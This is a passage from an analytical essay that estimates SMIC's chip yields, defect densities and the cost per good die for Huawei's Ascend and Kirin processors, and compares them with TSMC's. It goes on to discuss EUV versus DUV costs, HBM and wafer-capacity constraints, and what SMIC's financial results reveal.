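The table supports part of the large-die argument. Cutress treats a defect density below 0.5 as usually good, and every row is well below that. Even in the most pessimistic row, SMIC's phone-chip yield is respectable. But TSMC would get 63% from the same Ascend die. Die size therefore accounts for the drop from 91% to 63%, while the further drop to 20% requires more than three times TSMC's defect density. The gap between the two companies comes from that difference in defect density, and a large die widens it.

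SemiAnalysis's own figure of 0.14 defects per square centimetre implies a low yield for large AI chips. Nvidia's H100 die measures 814 square millimetres and would yield 32% at that defect density. Patel and colleagues calculated that 30,000 wafers a month would supply over 10 million H100-type dies a year "even with 50% yields". A 32% yield would cut that total by about a third.

These numbers help explain the Financial Times's report that SMIC's yield was "less than one-third of TSMC's." One company's yield is a third of another's on the same die when the die area multiplied by the difference in defect density equals ln 3, or about 1.1. On the 910B's die, that difference is 0.165 defects per square centimeter, which puts SMIC at about 0.24 if TSMC is at 0.07. A 20% yield implies the same density, so the two reports are consistent if the newspaper's sources had a large AI die in mind.

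The low figures don't fit if the sources meant a phone chip. A third of 91% is 30%, and a 30% yield on the Kirin 9020 implies a defect density of about 0.87, at which SMIC would get one good 910B die from every four wafers. Sales also make a 30% phone yield unlikely. Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026) covers the period since 2023. About 450 dies of the Kirin 9020's size fit on a wafer, so 100 million good ones would take some 7,000 wafers a month over three years at an 83% yield and 20,000 at 30%. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's total capacity for 7nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and it was smaller before that. A 30% yield would have been possible, but production would have taken up a very large share of that capacity. The calculation is rough, since some of Huawei's products may use smaller Kirin chips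 or older ones from TSMC.

The 2023 defect density of 0.14 per square centimetre still conflicts with the 20% yield in 2024. At that density, the 910B should have yielded 39%. Parametric losses could explain the gap, but only if about half of the dies without a killer defect were too slow or used too much power. Patel and colleagues called parametric yield the more important number but didn't know what it was. The 20% figure may also cover only flawless dies, or early ones made on N+1. Alternatively, the defect density may have risen by 2024 as machines broke down and SMIC moved on to a harder product, or the 0.14 figure may have been wrong.

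In 2026, Epoch AI did the calculation in the opposite direction. It assumed a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020 and found that the same defect density would give 12% on an 800 square millimetre die. The 70% is an illustrative assumption, not a reported yield. It implies a density of 0.26 defects per square centimetre and an 18% yield on the 910B's die, so a 70% phone yield is consistent with a 20% Ascend yield. The lower end of CSIS's 50–70% estimate for phone chips is much harder to reconcile with 20% on Ascend, because a defect density that gave a 50% Kirin yield would leave only about 3% of Ascend dies working.

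These conversions depend on the yield formula, because a given yield implies more defects if they cluster. Under the negative binomial model with a clustering parameter of 2, a 20% yield on the 910B implies a defect density of 0.37 instead of 0.24, and the Kirin's estimated yield falls from 72% to 64%. A defect density for SMIC calculated from a press report could easily be wrong by half, even if the reported yield is right.

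### Selling dies with dead cores

The formula counts every die with a defect as lost, so it leaves out the dies that Huawei can salvage. CSET found that 910B models have 20 to 25 active AI cores, compared with 30 to 32 on the original 910 that TSMC made. It suggested that either the new die still had 32 cores and SMIC's yields were too low for Huawei to use them all, or Huawei had designed a smaller die with fewer cores to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity.

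Die photographs published later and reported on by Tom's Hardware don't match either explanation. The 910B's die has 25 cores, so Huawei wasn't hiding another seven. It also measures 666 square millimetres, much bigger than the 910's 456. A weaker version of the capacity explanation still holds, because Huawei gave each core an extra vector unit and increased the largest shared cache from 32 to 192 megabytes. A die with 32 of the new cores would have been even bigger.

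Yield is a more likely reason for the models with fewer than 25 active cores. CSET believes Huawei cut the top model, the 910B1, from 25 active cores to 24, which allows one of the 25 cores on each die to be defective. Companies also switch off working cores to create cheaper models, so core counts alone don't show how many dies are defective.

How much this helps depends on how much of the die can tolerate a defect. Suppose the 25 cores take up 30% of the 910B's area, or 8 square millimetres each, and that the rest has to be perfect. (The 30% is a guess, since Huawei hasn't published a layout.) At a defect density of 0.24:

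- the other 70% of the die is free of defects exp(−0.24 × 4.66) = 33% of the time;
- all 25 cores also work in 62% of those cases, which gives the familiar 20%;
- at least 24 work in 92% of them, which gives 30%.

Allowing one dead core raises the sellable yield from 20% to 30%. Allowing five adds only another two or three percentage points, because nearly all the remaining losses come from defects outside the cores. Chipmakers usually build spare rows into large memories as well. If these could repair defects in another fifth of the die, the maximum sellable yield would rise to about 45%.

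The Financial Times's 40% yield is therefore compatible with a 20% yield of perfect dies if, as CSIS says, the 40% includes partly working ones. But if the 20% already includes salvaged dies, SMIC's process is worse than the table suggests. If the cores can tolerate defects but the rest of the die must be perfect, a sellable yield of 20% means a defect density of about 0.35.

### Smaller dies in the Ascend 950

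Huawei's other response was to make the dies smaller. At a defect density of 0.24, shrinking the die from the 910C's 665 square millimetres to the Ascend 950's 400 raises the yield from 20% to 38%. A wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get about three times as many good ones from each wafer.

To achieve this, Huawei cut the total area of the main dies in each package from 1,330 square millimetres to about 800. It seems to have moved some functions to other dies, since a purported photograph of one version of the 950 shows what Epoch AI takes to be separate input-output dies on either side of the main pair. The original 910 also had one input-output die, made on an older and cheaper 16nm process. Extra dies save area on the difficult process but add parts to join during packaging.

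Epoch AI infers that Huawei shrank its dies because of yield. Huawei hasn't confirmed this, but it would have had less reason to shrink its 666 square millimetre dies if it had been confident of their yields.

The 950 also moves from N+2 to N+3, and nobody has published a defect density for N+3. If it were as high as 0.40, the 950's smaller die would yield 20%, no better than the 910B. Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 less mature than TSMC's N6, despite its similar transistor density. Tom's Hardware warns that yield in the metal wiring can collapse once alignment errors exceed what the design allows. Goldman Sachs estimates a 23% yield for SMIC's advanced chips in 2026. If that applied to the 950's dies, the defect density would be about 0.37, roughly 50% higher than the density implied by a 20% yield on the 910B.

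## What a good die costs at SMIC and at TSMC

The cost of a good die depends on the cost of the wafer and the number of working dies on it:

cost per good die = wafer cost / (dies per wafer × die yield)

If a wafer costs $10,000 to make and holds 80 dies the size of the Ascend 910B's, each good die costs $125 at a perfect yield, $313 at 40% and $625 at 20%.

The price a customer pays for a wafer differs from what the wafer costs the foundry to make. In *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, Jones (2020) calculates that cost from the blank wafer, labour, maintenance, power and water, consumables, and depreciation on the factory and its machines. To set the price, the foundry adds a gross margin that covers research, overheads and profit. SMIC doesn't publish its costs for 7nm wafers, and only press reports give its prices.

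### What DUV adds to the cost of a wafer

In 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5nm chips without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55% to 60%. Lithography makes up about 30% of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so the total processing cost would rise by 17% or 18%, which they rounded to about 20%. They expected lower yields to raise costs further. This calculation keeps the other 70% of the cost fixed, but spacer patterning also needs extra deposition and etching, so the result may be a little low.

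Fred Chen argues on the chip-industry website SemiWiki that DUV is often cheaper than EUV. Chen uses relative patterning costs from a 2021 EUV workshop, which put two immersion exposures with their etches well below the cost of one EUV exposure, and four below the cost of two EUV exposures. SADP saves more, because it doubles the number of lines without a second exposure. Chen also thinks EUV has less of an advantage at 7nm than its resolution suggests, because at a 40 nm pitch its image is still too blurred to print the ends of lines well. An EUV layer therefore needs a separate exposure to cut the lines, just as a DUV layer does.

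Both of Chen's comparisons are between two immersion exposures and one EUV exposure. Van den Brink forecast that 7nm would take 34 steps with immersion or 9 with EUV, which is closer to four to one. At that ratio, immersion is cheaper only if an EUV exposure costs more than 3.8 times as much as an immersion exposure, and Chen's comparisons show only that it costs more than twice as much. Across a process of about 60 exposures, going without EUV would raise lithography costs by 36% if an EUV exposure costs twice as much as an immersion exposure and by 13% if it costs three times as much. At 3.8 times, lithography costs would be the same either way. The whole wafer would cost at most 11% more without EUV.

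Chen's argument is therefore stronger for N+2, with its double-patterned wiring, than for the quadruple-patterned lowest metal layer on N+3. It also leaves out yield, which matters far more than the cost of the exposures. Engineers quoted by Asia Times said 5nm chips made with DUV could cost several times as much as chips made with EUV, and put SMIC's likely 5nm yield at 30–40%. If a DUV wafer costs 20% more than an EUV wafer and 35% of its dies work, compared with 80% on the EUV wafer, each good die costs 2.7 times as much, so the engineers' estimate is compatible with a modest increase in wafer cost.

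TSMC's N7 uses only DUV, so comparing SMIC's N+2 with it should show no added cost from lacking EUV. That cost appears only when the comparison is with N6 or N7+, which use EUV, and it is probably larger for N+3 than for N+2.

Depreciation may create a bigger cost gap than EUV does. TSMC writes off its equipment over five years, and Jones says the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half once the equipment is written off. N7 went into volume production in 2018, so TSMC finished writing off its first N7 machines around 2023. Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC was still filling its first 7nm factory in 2024. Even with the same machines and process, SMIC's wafers could currently cost twice as much to make as TSMC's.

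### A comparison on 910B-size dies

CSET's *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* gives a modelled 2020 price of $9,346 for a TSMC 7nm wafer. Jones, whose company sells competing cost models, objected that CSET had assumed the same margins and cost shares for every process. Jones found CSET's prices too low for old processes and too high for 5nm, but gave no figure for 7nm.

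TSMC's 7nm wafer price has probably risen since. TrendForce's *TSMC 2nm Reportedly Up 10–20%, Far Below Rumored 50%* (2025) relayed a forecast of single-digit increases at 7nm for 2026, and Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that TSMC has told customers to expect increases at 7nm and all newer nodes. Epoch AI uses $16,000 to $19,000 for a 5nm wafer, and a 7nm wafer should cost much less.

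The only public figure for SMIC's prices comes from the Financial Times in February 2024. Tom's Hardware reports that it put them 40% to 50% above TSMC's for similar processes. The table applies that premium to CSET's price and assumes 80 dies per wafer.

| | Price per wafer | Good dies per wafer | Price per good die | Multiple of TSMC's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 63% yield | $9,346 | 50 | $185 | 1 |
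| SMIC, 40% yield | $13,100–14,000 | 32 | $410–440 | 2.2–2.4 |
| SMIC, 20% yield | $13,100–14,000 | 16 | $820–880 | 4.4–4.7 |

An error in CSET's price would change the dollar figures but not the multiples, which depend only on the premium and the two yields. Yield has a larger effect than the premium. A 20% yield at SMIC more than triples the price of a good die before the premium is added. If TSMC's yield were 55%, as N7's published defect density implies, the multiples would fall to about 2 and 4.

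The comparison assumes that SMIC charges by the wafer, as foundries normally do, so Huawei pays for the bad dies. But the Financial Times's sources gave prices for "products". If they meant working chips, Huawei would pay $260 to $280 per die and SMIC would bear the cost of the bad ones. SMIC would then receive about $8,300 to $8,900 per wafer at a 40% yield and half that at 20%. Both amounts are less than TSMC charges for a wafer and quite possibly less than SMIC's cost.

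Prices are also a poor guide to costs. In a reply to Chen's post *SMIC reportedly to produce 5nm Huawei chips despite sanctions*, someone who had supplied designs for SMIC's 28nm process pointed out that Samsung routinely charges less for wafers than TSMC, whatever its yield. CSET assumes that operating profit is about 36% of TSMC's revenue, which would put TSMC's cost for the $9,346 wafer at about $6,000. If SMIC earned the same margin, its wafers would cost 1.4 to 1.5 times as much to make as TSMC's. If it only broke even, they would cost 2.2 to 2.3 times as much, and a good die at a 20% yield would cost about seven times as much as TSMC's.

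Huawei's purchases from TSMC provide a check on the $185. Epoch AI says Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which it describes as a shell company. That is about $170 for each of the 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues counted, or $250 each using CSIS's lower count of 2 million. At CSET's wafer price, $500 million would buy about 53,500 wafers, so the two die counts imply yields of 68% and 47%, compared with 63% in the table.

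This agreement is encouraging but not conclusive. If Huawei also bought dies through other companies, the $500 million covers only some of them and the true price per die was higher. The two numbers also may not be independent, since an analyst could have estimated the die count from the spending and an assumed wafer price.

### How much of an AI chip's price is logic

The Ascend 910C contains two of these dies and 128 GB of HBM. The memory costs about $1,900 at Epoch AI's assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, which Epoch AI calls very conservative. Two SMIC dies cost $820 to $880 at a 40% yield and $1,640 to $1,750 at 20%, so Huawei spends less on logic than on memory even at the lower yield.

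Packaging failures raise the cost of each working chip. If 75% of 910Cs survive packaging, as CSIS's sources said, and Huawei can't recover parts from the rest, the logic and memory in each working chip cost about $3,700 at a 40% die yield and $4,800 at 20%. At the 20% die yield, raising the packaging yield from 75% to 95% would save about $1,000 per chip, almost as much as the $1,100 saved by doubling the die yield.

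Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's newer chip with HBM, though it says there is no authoritative figure. The chip has two smaller dies, and about 140 of these dies fit on a wafer. At Goldman Sachs's estimated 23% yield and the same wafer prices as above, the pair would cost $800 to $850, or about 4% of the chip's price. N+3 wafers probably cost more than N+2 wafers, but even at double the wafer price, the dies would account for less than a tenth of the chip's price.

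Low yields matter more for cheaper chips, because the die takes up a larger share of the price. Morgan Stanley put the 910B's price at 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000, and at a 20% yield its single die would take up about 12% of that. Huawei would still have plenty of room for profit if customers pay that price. At the same wafer prices and about 450 dies per wafer, a good die for the Kirin 9020 phone processor would cost $40 to $43 at SMIC with a 72% yield, compared with about $23 at TSMC with a 91% yield. These amounts are much smaller, but phone makers watch component costs closely.

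### Wafers or memory

A low yield also uses up wafers that SMIC could have sold to other customers. A million good 910B-size dies take about 31,000 wafers at a 40% yield and 62,000 at 20%, compared with 20,000 at TSMC's 63%. If a quarter of the packages fail, a million finished 910Cs would take 83,000 wafers at a 40% die yield and 167,000 at 20%.

In 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity for 7nm and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The million 910Cs would take 12% of the 2026 capacity at a 40% yield and 23% at 20%. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. The claim would be correct per year, since 20,000 wafers a month would produce 3.8 million good dies a year at a 20% yield and 7.7 million at 40%.

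Patel and colleagues concluded that HBM was the bottleneck. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SMIC could make the dies for 300,000 of them with about 4,200 wafers a month, even if its yield were 20% and a quarter of the packages failed. Patel and colleagues also noted that in trade talks China had asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

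Epoch AI agrees that memory is the main limit for now. But half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips in its 2026 estimate are 950PRs, which Huawei builds with slower memory that is easier to get. All the 950s in the estimate, about 1.07 million chips, would need roughly 5,400 wafers a month at a 23% yield, not counting packaging losses. That would leave most of SMIC's forecast capacity for other products.

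In the DigiTimes article *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) call SMIC's limited capacity a more immediate constraint than the ability to design chips. This could be true even if Huawei is short of memory, because a smaller company with enough memory may still be unable to get wafers, especially if Huawei is ahead of it in the queue. SMIC may also have less usable capacity than the 2025 forecast assumed.

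Yield would matter much more if memory became plentiful. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the available dies. Five million 910Cs need 10 million dies, which would take 26,000 wafers a month at a 40% yield and 52,000 at 20%, before packaging losses. At the lower yield, SMIC would have almost no capacity left for phone chips or other AI chip designers. Epoch AI points out that Huawei could also use more logic per gigabyte of memory, which would make SMIC's output more of a constraint.

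### What SMIC's accounts reveal

SMIC (2026) reported second-quarter revenue of $3.0 billion and a gross margin of 25.3%, up from 20.1% in the first quarter. For the third quarter, 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives revenue of $3.19 billion, a gross margin of 29.9% and factories running at 97.3% of capacity. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC has told customers to expect "fairer pricing". Full factories and rising prices show strong demand, but a foundry can raise prices in a shortage regardless of its yields.

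The revenue figures help test the estimates of 7nm output. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per 8-inch-equivalent wafer in the third quarter. One 12-inch wafer, the size SMIC uses for advanced chips, counts as 2.25 of these, according to the company's *2025 年半年度报告* (2025). The average is therefore about $2,270 per 12-inch wafer, far below the $13,100 or more in the comparison above.

Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 7nm-class wafers a month by the end of 2025. If SMIC had sold that many each month at $13,100 apiece, they would have brought in about $1.8 billion, or 58% of the quarter's wafer revenue. All its other wafers would then have averaged about $470 per 8-inch equivalent. That is hard to believe in a year of rising prices, because SMIC's average across all products was $907 in 2025, according to The Standard's *SMIC's profit surges 39pc last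 year*. Selling half as many 7nm wafers would raise the average for the rest to a more plausible $755. Either SMIC sells far fewer 7nm-class wafers than the capacity estimates suggest, or it charges much less for them than the Financial Times's premium implies.

Smartphone chips accounted for 14.3% of wafer revenue, or about $440 million, which would pay for at most 11,000 wafers a month at $13,100 each. Huawei's reported Kirin sales would have required 20,000 a month at a 30% yield, which is another reason to doubt that phone-chip yields are so low. The comparison is rough because the sales figure is an average over three years and SMIC may count some of Huawei's chips in other categories.

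SMIC's profits are much less informative, because it doesn't report margins by process. Depreciation makes up about 42% of its cost of sales, so margins rise when factories are full, even if yields stay the same. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, credited the third quarter's unexpectedly high revenue to AI-related demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. SMIC can make many of these chips on older processes.

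Those other products could easily hide a weak result at 7nm. Suppose SMIC sold 10,000 7nm-class wafers a month at $13,100 and made no gross profit on them. The rest of the business would need a 34% gross margin to produce the 29.9% that SMIC reported overall. At 22,500 wafers a month, it would need 41%. A 41% margin looks high for SMIC, but neither figure is impossible during a shortage. Net profit is even harder to interpret, because gains on stakes in other companies, many of them investment funds, added $194 million in the second quarter and losses on them subtracted $23 million in the third.

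State subsidies make the two companies' costs harder to compare. Evertiq quotes an analyst who calls SMIC and Huawei the biggest beneficiaries of China's subsidies to counter US restrictions, and Lowy Institute's *Are US export controls making China's chip industry more innovative* points to a third round of the state's "Big Fund" for chipmaking. In 2023, Patel and colleagues assumed that subsidies would help make SMIC's 5nm-class process economic. None of these sources gives a subsidy per wafer.

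Direct grants to SMIC appear fairly small, judging by its figures. It recorded $113 million of other operating income in the second quarter, including government funding. If all of that had gone to 22,500 7nm-class wafers a month, it would have been worth about $1,700 a wafer, or 13% of the assumed price. Outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries put in $1.23 billion that quarter, or two-thirds of its capital spending. SMIC doesn't name these shareholders in its results. If they include state funds willing to accept a low return, SMIC can sell 7nm wafers for less than a commercial investor would require, and the 40% to 50% premium understates their real cost.
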